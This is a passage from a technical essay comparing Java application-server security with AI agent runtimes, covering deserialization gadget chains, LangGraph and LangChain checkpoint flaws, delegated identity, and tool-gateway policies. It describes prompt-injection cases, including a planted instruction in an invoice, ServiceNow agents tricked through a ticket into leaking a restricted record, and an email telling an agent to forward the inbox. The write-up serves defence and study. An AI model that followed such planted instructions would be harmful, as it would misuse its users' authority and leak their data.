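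The checker must also cover every route to the resource. Java's developers had to put checks in more than 1,000 methods. An agent with a few narrow tools needs far fewer checks, but a general shell or a stored password can open many routes. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their security argument fails if an agent keeps credentials, direct access to files or another connection that bypasses AgentKernel. They have not yet measured how their design performs under attack.

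## Can saved objects and agent state be restored safely?

The attackers who defeated Java's Security Manager started with hostile code inside the process. Outsiders could also attack application servers with data alone, a threat the Security Manager did little to address. The servers rebuilt program objects from bytes received over the network, so an attacker who sent the right bytes could make a server run commands.

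Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into bytes, and deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. Application servers needed both for remote calls. When a teller's program calls a component on another machine, Java's own protocol for remote calls sends the values across the network as serialized objects. Many servers also serialize website visitors' sessions so that another machine can take over if one fails. Passivation stores an idle component's state in much the same way.

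Agent runtimes also need to save and restore state. While the bank's agent waits for a supervisor to approve a payment, its runtime may save a checkpoint that holds the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and the next step. Hours later, perhaps on another machine, the runtime restores the checkpoint and continues.

### How restoring an object can run code

Java's serialization format records each object's class and data. The receiving program reads the class name, finds that class among the code it can load, creates an object and fills in the data. Some objects need further work before a program can use them, so the author of a class can add a method that Java calls automatically while rebuilding the object.

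*Deserialization Gadget Chains are not a Pathological Problem in Android* (Kreyssig, Riom et al., 2025) gives the example of a hash table, which stores each entry under a number computed from its key. That number may differ between Java virtual machines, so Java must recompute it for every key when restoring the table. The key's class supplies the code for this, and the saved bytes name the class, so whoever wrote the bytes decides which code runs.

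An attacker can combine methods that the program already has but cannot add new code this way. Each method is usually harmless by itself. A method is called a gadget if it works on data the attacker can control. A gadget chain begins with a method that Java calls automatically while it rebuilds an object. That method calls another method on an inner object, which the attacker has chosen so that the call runs code written for a different purpose. That code then calls a method on another object the attacker chose, and the calls continue until one of them does something powerful, such as starting a program.

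The program cannot protect itself by checking the result. *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities* (Sayar, Bartel and colleagues, 2022) explains that Java rebuilds the whole object before the program can check its type. If the bank's program expects text and receives something else, the check fails, but the chain has already run. The chain can use classes that the program itself never uses, as long as they are on its classpath, the collection of code that Java can load.

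### The 2015 disclosures

On 28 January 2015, Gabriel Lawrence and Chris Frohoff gave a little-noticed conference talk about these dangers. Eckenfels and Gregory's *Apache Commons statement to widespread Java object de-serialisation vulnerability* describes a major finding of the talk as a way to execute arbitrary Java functions. The gadgets came from Apache Commons Collections, a free library of data structures that many Java products include.

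On 6 November 2015, Stephen Breen of FoxGlove Security published working attacks on the newest versions of five products in *What Do WebLogic, WebSphere, JBoss, Jenkins, OpenNMS, and Your Application Have in Common?* (breenmachine, 2015). WebLogic, WebSphere and JBoss were application servers from Oracle, IBM and Red Hat. Jenkins automates the building of software, and OpenNMS monitors networks. The attacks needed no login, and none of the products had a patch.

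The servers accepted serialized objects in many places, including web requests, cookies and administration tools. In breenmachine's experience, most of these objects travelled through channels other than ordinary web pages. Companies were unlikely to expose WebSphere's vulnerable management connection to the internet, but anyone on the same internal network could attack it.

According to Apache Commons, nobody told its security team about the problems before they became public. On 10 November, while still preparing patches, Oracle issued an alert confirming that attackers could exploit the flaw in WebLogic over a network without a username or password. In November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the WebLogic flaw as one that attackers had exploited, according to GCVE, a public vulnerability database. Sayar and colleagues report that in 2016 an attacker used a Java deserialization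 flaw in a web server to take control of 2,000 computers at San Francisco's transport agency.

Security organisations disagreed about which software was at fault. CERT/CC's *Apache Commons Collections Java library insecurely deserializes data* (2015) treated the library as vulnerable and warned that merely having it on the classpath might expose an application. MITRE, which runs the standard numbering system for vulnerabilities, wrote in *Assign CVE for common-collections remote code execution on deserialisation flaw* (2015) that it had no plans to give the library its own number. However, LevelBlue's *Protecting Your Sites from Apache.Commons Vulnerabilities* lists separate numbers for WebSphere, WebLogic and JBoss.

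Sayar and colleagues also say the fault lies with programs that deserialize untrusted data, since the gadgets only make an attack easier. Apache's developers still changed the library, which by default no longer deserializes certain risky classes. This stopped the published attacks in every product that adopted the new version. But for one of the chains, the change altered only one of the four gadgets that came from the library, so an attacker might still use the other three in a new chain.

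Updating the library was laborious too, because separate class loaders let each application bring its own version, and administrators had to find and replace every copy. On one WebLogic installation, breenmachine found a copy that came with the server and others that came with Jenkins.

### Why role checks and transactions did not help

A gadget chain can run before the managed container checks the caller's role or starts a transaction. The server has to read a request to learn which method to call and with what arguments. If it rebuilds whatever objects the request contains as it reads, the attacker's chain runs at that point.

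Restricting the transfer method to a single trusted teller would therefore not reduce the bank's exposure, because the attacker never calls that method. Requiring a login before the server reads any objects would keep strangers out, but it would not stop an employee with a valid login or someone who had stolen one.

Rolling back a transaction does not help either, because it undoes database changes but cannot take back a password that has left the machine or stop a program that has already started.

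The chain also runs with the privileges of the server's process. At the bank, that process has connections to the account databases, so the attacker could reach the accounts without going through AccountTransfer. Running the server in an OS container or microVM would protect other workloads but not those connections.

### How gadgets enter libraries

To find out where gadgets come from, Sayar and colleagues ran 256,515 experiments. They tested 19 public exploits that could run commands on a victim's machine against many versions of the 14 libraries involved and 147 versions of Java. When an exploit failed with one version of a library but worked with the next, they compared the two versions to see what the developers had changed.

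The changes looked harmless. In eight of the 14 libraries, the developers had added a class. In three, they had made an existing class serializable. In two, they had added methods, and in one, they had made a private class public. Commons Collections gained a gadget used in several of the exploits when its developers made another kind of map serializable, which must have seemed like a convenience for users.

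The experiments also showed that published warnings missed some affected versions. The collection of exploits listed one affected version of a library from the web framework Vaadin, and the study found 135 more.

Six of the 14 libraries had never received a patch. In the other eight, gadgets survived for between a few months and almost 12 years, and almost six years on average. Some disappeared only because developers removed or rewrote code for other reasons. Removing a class can break programs that depend on it, so library developers have a reason to hesitate to remove one, especially if they think the fault lies in someone else's program.

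A routine library update can therefore make a harmless restore dangerous, even though the bank's own code hasn't changed. A reviewer who approved that code last year would have had no reason to object.

### How applications were repaired

Sayar and colleagues also manually reviewed 104 published vulnerability records and judged that 95 of them involved applications that deserialized data an attacker could control. They could work out how the developers had responded in 58 of these cases.

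| Remedy | Cases |
|---|---|
| Turn off serialization or deserialization | 11 |
| Allow only listed classes | 11 |
| Block listed classes | 10 |
| Add checks to the serializable classes | 8 |
| Upgrade a library | 7 |
| Restrict access to a network port | 4 |
| Turn off a protocol | 3 |
| None, because support for the product had ended | 3 |
| Change the configuration | 1 |

In nearly a quarter of the 58 cases, the vendor offered a workaround and left the vulnerable code unchanged. Closing a port, for example, protects a server until someone opens the port again or installs the software on a new machine.

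An application can also remain vulnerable after a library upgrade. The developers of Atlassian's Bamboo, another tool for building software, responded to one deserialization flaw by upgrading a library. The upgrade did not prevent a second flaw, which they addressed by adding lists of allowed and blocked classes.

The researchers could not obtain the application's code for 36 of the 95 records, so the table may not represent commercial products well. The 19 exploits came from one public collection, so libraries outside it may contain gadgets that the study could not detect.

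### Why Android looked different

Kreyssig and colleagues doubted that gadget chains were as common as such results suggested. Earlier research had concentrated on a few libraries already known to contain chains. Android was a good place to test the idea because its apps send one another serialized objects. A hostile app might use a chain to make a more privileged app act on its behalf, which is known as a confused deputy attack.

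They first checked whether apps accepted such objects unsafely. Of 100 popular apps, 46 had one kind of unsafe entry point and nine had another, even on current versions of Android. On older versions, which about half of devices still ran, the number rose to 88.

They then built a tool, AndroChain, to search for chains in Android's own libraries and 1,200 others that apps commonly use. It initially reported 3,798 possible chains. The researchers examined the methods these chains had in common, set the tool to ignore 78 that were false alarms, and ran it again. After six runs, no chains that threatened security remained.

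The tool analyzes code without running it, so it can miss calls that a program determines only at run time. But it did about as well as the best existing tools on the known Java exploits, which gives some reason to trust the result.

The two studies are consistent, because an attack needs both a program that restores untrusted objects and a usable chain among the classes that program can load. Android apps often met the first condition, but their libraries apparently did not meet the second. The application servers of 2015 met both, since they shipped with many libraries and loaded more with every application. A company cannot infer from the Android result that its own server is safe, and that result could change as Android's libraries change.

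### Filters and their limits

After the 2015 disclosures, Java added a deserialization filter under a proposal called JEP 290. The filter checks the name of each class in the incoming bytes and can reject the class before Java creates an object from it, whereas the type check came too late to help. A program can also limit the size and depth of what it restores.

A single filter for a whole process works poorly for an application server because it has to permit every class that any hosted application needs. JEP 415, delivered in Java 17, lets a program choose a filter for each restore, so the code that reads tellers' requests can use a stricter filter than the code that reloads a shopping cart.

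Developers still have to decide which classes to refuse. A blocklist names classes known to be dangerous, and it is easy to add because the application keeps working. It fails when someone discovers a new gadget chain or a library update creates one. Sayar and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete list of the gadgets in Java's libraries.

An allow-list permits only the classes that the application needs and refuses all others, including gadgets nobody has found yet. Working out which classes the application needs is difficult. Sayar and colleagues found that all ten vulnerable applications they examined declared very general types, such as a list that can hold any object. An allow-list based on those declarations would have to admit every serializable class, which would make it useless. The developers might know what the list holds, but they may have forgotten or left the company.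 Someone also has to update the allow-list whenever the application changes.

The more thorough fix is to stop sending objects. InfoQ (2015) recommended formats such as JSON, XML or Protobuf, which carry text, numbers and simple structures. The receiving program then creates objects of the types its own developers chose. But InfoQ warned that WebSphere's management connection already used XML, and that the XML contained an encoded serialized Java object, which the server restored. A format therefore protects a program only if the incoming data cannot determine which classes of object the program creates.

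### The same fault in agent frameworks

The agent framework LangGraph stores checkpoints in JSON or in msgpack, a compact binary format. Both can hold pure data, but LangGraph's developers extended them so that a checkpoint could also describe Python objects for the runtime to rebuild. This helps when an agent's state contains more than text and numbers, but it also brought back the risk that data-only formats are meant to avoid, which is that loading a checkpoint could run malicious code.

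A flaw published in November 2025 affected LangGraph's default way of saving checkpoints. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) explains that LangGraph normally used msgpack but fell back to a JSON mode if malformed text made msgpack fail. Restoring a checkpoint saved in JSON mode could run arbitrary Python code. According to Docker's *CVE-2025-64439*, an attacker had to get the application to save harmful content in this mode. An attacker might be able to do this just by influencing the agent's input, without access to the database. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint library stopped restoring custom objects from JSON mode.

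Prompt injection could similarly exploit a flaw in the related framework LangChain, which NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) dates to 23 December 2025. LangChain marks its own saved objects so that it can identify them later. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the functions that saved data did not neutralise this marker when it appeared in outside data. When LangChain loaded that data, it treated it as one of its own objects.

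An application could be vulnerable even if it restored only data it had saved itself. According to OSV, the most common route is through extra fields in a model's reply, which an attacker can influence through prompt injection. Some of LangChain's functions for streaming replies saved and restored these fields internally. In the bank's case, a sentence in an invoice could influence the model's reply, and restoring that reply could do the harm without any tool call.

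The attacker could not create arbitrary Python objects, because LangChain already restored only classes from its own packages. But some of those classes contact the network or use files as soon as a program creates an object from them. The attacker could also make LangChain copy secrets, such as the key to a paid service, from the program's settings into the restored data. The fix neutralised the marker, reduced the set of classes that LangChain restores by default and turned off automatic secret loading. LangChain's JavaScript version had the same kind of flaw, according to Averlon's *CVE-2025-68665*.

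Three LangGraph flaws followed in 2026. OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) covers a cache that could fall back to pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Restoring a pickled object can run code. GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) cover flaws in checkpoints.

| Published | What LangGraph restored | Who could influence it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | cached results | anyone able to write to the cache, if the developer had turned caching on | version 4.0.0 of the checkpoint library turns off the fallback to pickle by default |
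| March 2026 | msgpack checkpoints | anyone able to alter stored checkpoints | an allow-list, strict only if the operator switches it on |
| June 2026 | JSON checkpoints | anyone able to alter stored checkpoints | version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint library |

These flaws were much harder to exploit than those of 2015, which let anyone who could connect to a server attack it. LangGraph's developers knew of no attacks through the two checkpoint flaws. They noted that an intruder who can alter stored checkpoints has usually caused a serious incident already. But the flaws could make such an incident worse by letting the intruder run code inside the agent runtime, where cloud passwords may be available.

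The March fix also depends on the operator changing a setting. By default, LangGraph still restores types that are not on the list and only logs a warning. Some storage add-ons may not apply the list even in strict mode. GCVE marks version 1.0.10 as fixed, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) records no public patch. A company that installed the version marked as fixed without changing the setting could keep the permissive behaviour.

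Strict mode has an advantage over the Java filters because LangGraph can build the allow-list itself from the types that a developer declares for the agent's state. This avoids much of the work that made allow-lists hard to maintain in Java, provided the declarations are specific. Declaring that the state may hold any object would bring back the problem that Sayar and colleagues found.

### When restored text misleads the model

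Attackers may also be able to forge an agent's chat messages, a weakness that ordinary components mostly lack. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) describes a LangChain flaw, published in May 2026, in which some older functions restored objects of any class on LangChain's full list of trusted classes, which was broader than they needed. That list includes the classes for chat messages, so an attacker who could send structured data to an exposed application might have it restored as a message from the user, the model or even the system (the developer's standing instructions).

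This can cause harm without running any unknown code, because the false message can stay in the saved conversation and influence the model each time the agent resumes. An allow-list alone does not prevent this, because an agent that keeps a conversation must be able to restore messages. LangChain's developers deprecated the older functions, tightened the loading functions and told users to permit only the classes they need. Applications that reduced each request to plain text before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed.

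Plain text can also mislead the model. Suppose the bank's agent reads an invoice containing a planted instruction, then pauses for a supervisor's approval. The runtime saves the conversation, including the invoice, in a format that holds only data. When the runtime resumes, it restores the text correctly and runs no hostile code, but the model reads the planted instruction again and may follow it.

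A deserialization filter would not block this checkpoint, since it contains only ordinary text. LangGraph's developers advise companies to restrict who can write to the checkpoint store, which stops an intruder from altering a saved conversation. In this example, however, the runtime itself saved the instruction during normal operation.

When a conventional shopping cart component is restored, an instruction that a customer typed into its notes field would normally have no effect, because the cart's code only displays or stores the text.

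Integrity labels like those in Agent libOS can still help after a restore only if the runtime saves them with the text and protects both from changes. If the checkpoint holds only the text, the checker cannot distinguish the supplier's instruction from the teller's request.

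## Whose authority does an agent's action carry?

When the bank's agent requests a payment, the payment service has to check someone's permissions. The request comes from the agent's runtime, but a teller started the task, and a supplier wrote the invoice that names the payee. The teller is allowed to make transfers, the supplier is not, and the runtime may have its own account with different rights. Application server designers faced a simpler version of the choice of whose permissions to check whenever one component called another, and they offered two answers.

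### The caller's identity or a fixed one

By default, an EJB container passes the caller's identity along a chain of calls, so in the bank transfer it checks the teller's role at every call. Run-as replaces that identity with a fixed one for the calls a component makes. In one of Oracle's examples, a component named EmployeeService runs as "admin".

Suppose the bank builds such a component so that employees can correct their own phone numbers. The numbers are in a second component, StaffRecords, which accepts calls only from administrators.

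```
@RunAs("admin")
public class EmployeeService {

    @RolesAllowed("employee")
    public void update(String person, String field, String value) {
        staffRecords.change(person, field, value);
    }
}
```

The code doesn't limit `field` to phone numbers or `person` to the employee who is asking. A teller could therefore try to use it to raise their own salary. Whether this works depends on which identity the container uses for the second call.

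| Call | If the container passes on the caller's identity | If EmployeeService runs as admin |
|---|---|---|
| The teller calls EmployeeService | checks the teller as an employee and allows the call | checks the teller as an employee and allows the call |
| EmployeeService calls StaffRecords | checks the teller again and refuses | checks "admin" and allows the call |

Passing on the teller's identity would prevent the pay rise but also the phone number correction, because StaffRecords refuses every call from an ordinary employee. Run-as lets a company block ordinary users from an internal component and still offer them a limited service that depends on it. Red Hat's *Security Identity* illustrates this with a component that runs under "a private internal role". As with a privileged block in Java, the protection depends on the trusted code limiting what its callers can ask for.

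According to Oracle, run-as also covers every method of a component, so even a method that only looks up office addresses would call other components as an administrator. Run-as can also hide the original caller. Red Hat's *Jakarta Enterprise Beans Application Security* explains that calls made under run-as carry the name "anonymous" unless the developer sets another. If StaffRecords logged its callers by name, the log would not show who had asked for the pay rise.

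Some callers have no identity to pass on. The Eclipse Foundation's *Jakarta EE Platform* (2025) requires servers to let web pages call EJB components even when the visitor has not logged in. It encourages developers to use run-as for these calls, so that the visitor's request reaches the component with a role the company chose.

Passing on the caller's identity has a different weakness when the second component is on another server, which receives the teller's name but no password or other proof. Oracle warns that the receiving server cannot authenticate the name and must trust the sender, as Oracle's GlassFish server does by default. An intruder who controlled one server might therefore be able to pose as any user when calling another. A payment service has the same weakness if it accepts an agent runtime's identification of the teller without proof.

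### When everyone shares one database account

Application servers often do not pass the user's identity on to the database. Oracle's *Introducing Database Security for Application Developers* describes the "One Big Application User" model, which many commercial products follow. Users log in to the application, which connects to the database under a single, highly privileged account.

At the bank, a hundred tellers might use AccountTransfer, but every change would reach the database from the same database account. If money went missing, the database's audit log would show that the application had changed a balance, but not which teller was responsible. Database roles would help little, since every request would have the same role. Each application that uses the data has to enforce its own rules for each user, and anyone who reaches the database by another route avoids those rules. Oracle's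 *Enabling and Configuring Proxy Users* adds that an attacker who compromises the shared account gains access to all the application's data.

Oracle's *Preserving User Identity in Multitiered Environments* describes two ways to tell the database which user is behind a request. With proxy authentication, the application server connects on behalf of a named user, so the database can apply that user's permissions and record what the user did. For users without database accounts, the application can attach a client identifier, a label identifying who made the request, but the label's reliability depends on the application that supplies it.

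Proxy authentication suits a chain with one server in the middle. According to the Eclipse Foundation's documentation for EclipseLink, a library that connects Java programs to databases, Oracle's database does not support proxy authentication across several middle tiers. An agent can add another middle tier, because the teller instructs the agent, the agent calls the application server, and the application server connects to the database.

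### What an agent can act as

An agent's builders can choose between the same two answers or give the agent narrower rights for each task.

| Authority | In the invoice example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's full rights | the agent may do anything the teller may do | text from other people can direct the use of all these rights |
| A service identity | the agent has its own account, whichever teller is asking | a user with fewer rights than the agent may gain some through it |
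| Rights delegated for one task | the agent may read this invoice and request one payment | somebody has to define the limits of the task |

An agent chooses which calls to make, so if it runs with a teller's full identity, it can open the customer files that the teller is allowed to open, even when its job is to pay an invoice.

Application servers offer little help with limiting an agent's rights. The Eclipse Foundation defines delegation as one party allowing another to use its credential, the information that proves its identity, but does not specify what a credential contains. The product therefore determines whether a teller can lend an agent only part of their authority. Some agent runtimes set such limits themselves, as Agent libOS does with its task ceilings.

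### An audit of agents with all their users' rights

OpenClaw, the personal agent that Zhang and colleagues audited, has all its user's rights. They describe its design as having no internal privilege boundary, though they did not measure this. The lack of a boundary explains why the flaws they collected matter.

The study covers 446 of the 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. It excludes 130 because the code change that fixed the flaw could not be recovered, and another 26 because the affected files contained no code that could be scanned. The project and GitHub's reviewers had rated 12 of the 446 as critical, 134 as high, 250 as medium and 50 as low.

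The largest group, 77 advisories, concerned authorisation bypass, in which someone gets past a check on what they may do. There were 31 for path traversal, which gives access to files outside an intended folder, and 30 for command injection, which lets outside input alter a system command. In OpenClaw, a caller who gets past a check may be able to use everything the owner can reach.

A model that refuses every harmful request does not solve this, because outside data can also do damage in the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues point to flaws of this kind, such as a web address that put a secret into an error message.

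To see whether developers could find such flaws automatically, the researchers wrote rules for two code scanners, 47 for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL. They based the rules on the 229 advisories published before 1 April and tested them on the 217 published later.

| Scanner | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

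The standard rules did poorly because they were written for conventional web applications, which do not build prompts or load skills. But the test was generous, because it counted a flaw as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, even if the warning was about a different problem.

False alarms were a bigger problem. On OpenClaw's full code in June 2026, the two scanners with the new rules produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged that only six of the 50 matched the kind of flaw the rule described.

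The scanners also missed many ownership flaws. Of ten that let a caller reach someone else's resource by supplying its identifier, Semgrep detected five and CodeQL six. Such code can look exactly like correct code to anyone who does not know which user should have access.

The study covers only reported flaws in OpenClaw, so it does not show how OpenClaw compares with other agents. A large number of advisories may partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws.

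### A broad default identity on Google's platform

A company can avoid giving an agent all of an employee's rights by running the agent on a managed platform under a service identity. On Google's Vertex AI, this identity is an account that Google creates and manages. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber identified two services whose default settings let a user with few permissions gain the rights of such an account.

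The first service, Agent Engine, hosts agents. A user with permission to update an agent could change the code of its tools, and that code ran under the agent's account. The account could read chat sessions, the agent's stored memories and files in the company's cloud storage, even if the user had no permission to read them.

The second service, Ray on Vertex AI, spreads large computing jobs over a group of machines. Google's standard "Viewer" role, meant for read-only access, gave its holders administrator control of the group's main machine. A viewer could then use another account, which Google had attached to that machine, to read and change the company's stored files and data tables. The account also had permission to obtain credentials for other accounts, but Google's limits on the machine's token blocked this.

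The cause is the same as in the EmployeeService example. Google checked whether the user could update the agent, and the agent's code then ran with greater rights than the user had, so anyone allowed to update an agent could also use its account. The bank could fix EmployeeService by accepting changes only to phone numbers. A similar restriction would not work in Agent Engine, because a user who can replace the agent's code can also remove the restriction.

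Google replied that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the findings to its product team.

*Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, reports a similar problem. Unit 42 deployed a test agent and found that its default account could read all the files in the customer project's cloud storage and download private software that Google used to run the service. The account's token was also valid for Gmail and Google Drive, but by default the account lacked the separate permission needed to open anyone's mail or documents.

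In response to Unit 42, Google documented how Vertex AI uses these accounts and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. This fixes the problem for customers who follow the advice, but they have to discover that the default is too broad and work out what each agent needs. Google has since changed the deployment process that Unit 42 used. Both teams demonstrated the weakness themselves and reported no attacks on customers.

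### One ServiceNow agent recruits another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support requests and other office work. By default, its Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts the task. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed that this arrangement can let a user gain additional rights.

In Costello's test, a user could create support tickets but could not read other people's. Instructions planted in one of the user's tickets misled an agent working for an administrator. That agent recruited a second agent that could read and change records, and the user obtained the contents of a restricted ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used the same weakness to give a user the administrator's role.

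No permission check failed, because both agents were acting for the administrator, who was allowed to read the restricted ticket. The second agent had tools that the first lacked, but it used the administrator's rights. ServiceNow's software checked who had started the task, but not who had written the text that changed it.

Three default settings made the second agent available. The language models on offer supported searching for other agents, agents deployed in the same place joined one team, and every published agent was visible to the rest of its team. Costello writes that customers often put agents in a team without realising it.

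According to Costello, ServiceNow updated its documentation and confirmed that it had intended this behaviour. Costello blamed the settings, telling The Hacker News that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" (*ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked*, 2025).

Costello advises companies to require a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email, and to put agents with different jobs in separate teams. AppOmni sells software that monitors agents, but both measures use ServiceNow's own settings. Separate teams limit which tools planted text can trigger but do not change whose rights those tools use, so an agent working for an administrator can still misuse anything in its own team.

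In this case, at least one company controlled all the agents and could change their settings. Reid and colleagues warn that a company loses this control when its agents deal with those of other organisations.

### Short-lived tokens and credential proxies

Google's default account had more rights than the users who could control it, and ServiceNow's agents used an administrator's rights to follow instructions from someone with fewer. An agent can therefore exceed the rights of the person directing it whether it runs under a service identity or a user's identity. Other remedies restrict the credentials themselves.

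Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a system that gives each agent its own identity instead of an account that several programs might share. Google issues the agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews it automatically. Google also ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate, so a thief who copies a token cannot use it from another machine. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says that this protection is on by default.

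Administrators grant permissions to each agent separately. If someone deletes an agent and deploys another with the same name and code, the new agent gets a new identity and none of the old permissions.

An agent can act under its own authority or under authority that a user has delegated. To let an agent work with their GitHub repositories, for example, a user signs in and consents, and the agent's requests then use a token issued for that user. This follows OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a person's behalf in another. The company can later revoke the access. Google's logs record both the agent and the user, information that is lost when requests go through a shared database account.

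A credential proxy goes further by keeping the token away from the agent. Google Cloud offers this to customers who combine its Agent Identity, Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise products. Such a proxy would handle the bank's payments as follows.

1. The teller signs in and allows the agent to use the payment service.
2. A credential manager encrypts the teller's token and stores it.
3. The agent sends its payment request to the gateway and proves its own identity.
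4. The gateway decrypts the token and uses it to contact the payment service.
5. The agent receives the result without ever having had the token.

Without the gateway, an agent that needs a password or token for an outside service fetches it from the credential manager. Code running inside the agent might then be able to read the credential, and the agent might use it for something other than its task. Anthropic had a similar concern when it moved access tokens out of reach of the code that Claude writes.

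These measures do more to prevent theft than misuse. Tying tokens to a certificate would make those in the Vertex AI reports less useful outside the agent, but hostile code running inside it could probably still use its identity. Google also keeps renewing the 24-hour certificate, so the agent's authority doesn't end after a day. The possible damage still depends on the permissions the administrator granted.

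A proxy would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because nobody stole a credential. The proxy would have forwarded the agents' requests with the administrator's authority. Limiting the first agent, and any agent it recruited, to reading and categorising that one ticket would have protected the restricted ticket.

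## Can an agent's permissions be declared in advance?

Somebody has to write down an agent's limits, such as "this ticket only", before it starts work. Application servers set limits for human users through declarative security, which keeps access rules separate from a component's logic. An auditor can check which roles may call which methods without reading the program. If only tellers can make transfers, a deployer can give supervisors the same right without involving the programmers.

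Such a rule covers a whole method. The rule on the bank's transfer method lets a teller move money out of any account at the bank. If the bank opened the method to customers, it would want each customer to move money only out of their own account. A list of roles cannot express that restriction, because the account is an argument of the call. The programmer has to add code inside the method to compare the account's owner with the caller, just as the payroll example needed a check in code to protect salaries. The deployer can neither see nor change the part of the policy written in these checks.

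### Why agents need finer rules

Even the list of tools an agent needs is hard to write in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the chat service Slack, so the agent now needs tools for reading mail and posting messages. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require the tool for sending email. Both Alice's request and the attacker's instruction reach the agent as text that a tool returned.

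The values an agent passes to a tool matter as much as which tool it calls. Posting a summary of the user's email to the user's own Slack account completes the task, but posting it to someone else's account leaks the email.

Some harm comes only from a combination of calls. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) point out in *Agent-Native Applications* that a database read may be acceptable on its own but may indicate data theft if the agent then sends a message outside the company. A rule that checks one call at a time will allow both if each is permitted separately.

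### A refund rule at a tool gateway

Amazon's AgentCore can check a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. It puts a gateway, a server that relays tool calls, between an agent and its tools. The gateway compares each call with rules written in Cedar, AWS's policy language. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can set these rules without modifying the agent's code, much as a deployer could. They can also describe a rule in English, which the service converts to Cedar.

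AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives this rule for a tool that pays refunds. The gateway address has been shortened here, and the comments after the double slashes have been added.

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,          // the kind of caller
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",  // the tool
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"            // the gateway
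)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&             // the login includes a name
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&   // the user is John
  context.input.amount < 500                  // the refund is below $500
};
```

All the conditions after `when` must hold.

Suppose an agent working for John requests a $450 refund for a defective product, as in a sample call from AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. The gateway identifies the user as John, finds that the rule covers this tool and checks that 450 is less than 500. It then forwards the call and returns the tool's result to the agent.

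If the agent requests exactly $500, the last condition fails. Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, so the gateway returns an error and the refund tool never receives the request. But AWS's own manual describes the rule as a limit of "$500 or less", which doesn't match the code. The mismatch is harmless here, and anyone who compares the rule with its description can find it in a minute, which is an advantage of short declared rules.

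The rule also doesn't restrict which orders the agent can refund. An instruction injected into a customer's complaint could lead John's agent to refund $450 on an order nobody complained about, and then do the same with the next order.

Cedar's default is safer than EJB's, which leaves methods open to everyone unless someone restricts them. In Cedar, a rule that forbids a call overrides every rule that permits it, so AWS customers can block one tool, or all of them, by adding a single rule. But the gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, and its policies cover only tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, a server can also offer documents and ready-made prompts, which the gateway always lets through.

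### Rules about a series of calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so its decision on a refund does not depend on how many refunds came before. AWS has therefore released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. The rule does not use up the approval, so an agent could apparently make the same sale twice in that hour.

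InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes another trap, in which two rules that differ by one word give different results. Suppose a company caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000 and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third.

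The gateway groups calls by a session identifier that the caller supplies, and a new session has no history. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore applies only within one session. If the agent's own process chose the identifier, hostile code in that process could restart the count by choosing a new one.

One of Cedar's strengths is that AWS provides tools to formally analyse a set of rules, but according to InfoQ these tools do not work on rules that refer to earlier calls. So reviewers get less help with those rules, which are also harder to read.

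### Sandbox policies and the behavioural envelope

Companies can also declare the limits of a sandbox. NVIDIA's OpenShell, the supervisor software in Red Hat's blueprint, takes each agent's limits from a policy file. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate an AI agent* (2026), the file lists which paths the agent may read and which it may also change, and the kernel blocks all others. Other sections cover the process and its network access. Some settings are locked when the sandbox is created, while administrators can change others as the agent runs. The file is plain text, so a company can review each change. Like other sandbox limits, though, these rules cannot distinguish a proper refund from an improper one.

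Luo and Leon-Garcia would put all of an application's limits into one specification. They call the behaviour it permits the behavioural envelope, which they define as a set of traces. A trace records one run, including the agents' actions, any changes to the application's structure and human reviewers' decisions.

```
E_S = { τ ∈ T : Permitted_S(τ) = 1 }
```

`T` is the set of all possible traces, `S` is the specification, and the envelope `E_S` is the set of traces that `S` permits. Because a trace covers a whole run, an envelope can exclude traces where a database read is followed by an outside message, yet include traces that have one without the other.

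One specification lets a coordinating agent make 25 tool calls and start three helpers. The run may cost at most one dollar and last at most three minutes, and a person must approve any note the agents write. Software outside the agents then allows each action, blocks it, removes or alters part of it, or refers it to a person.

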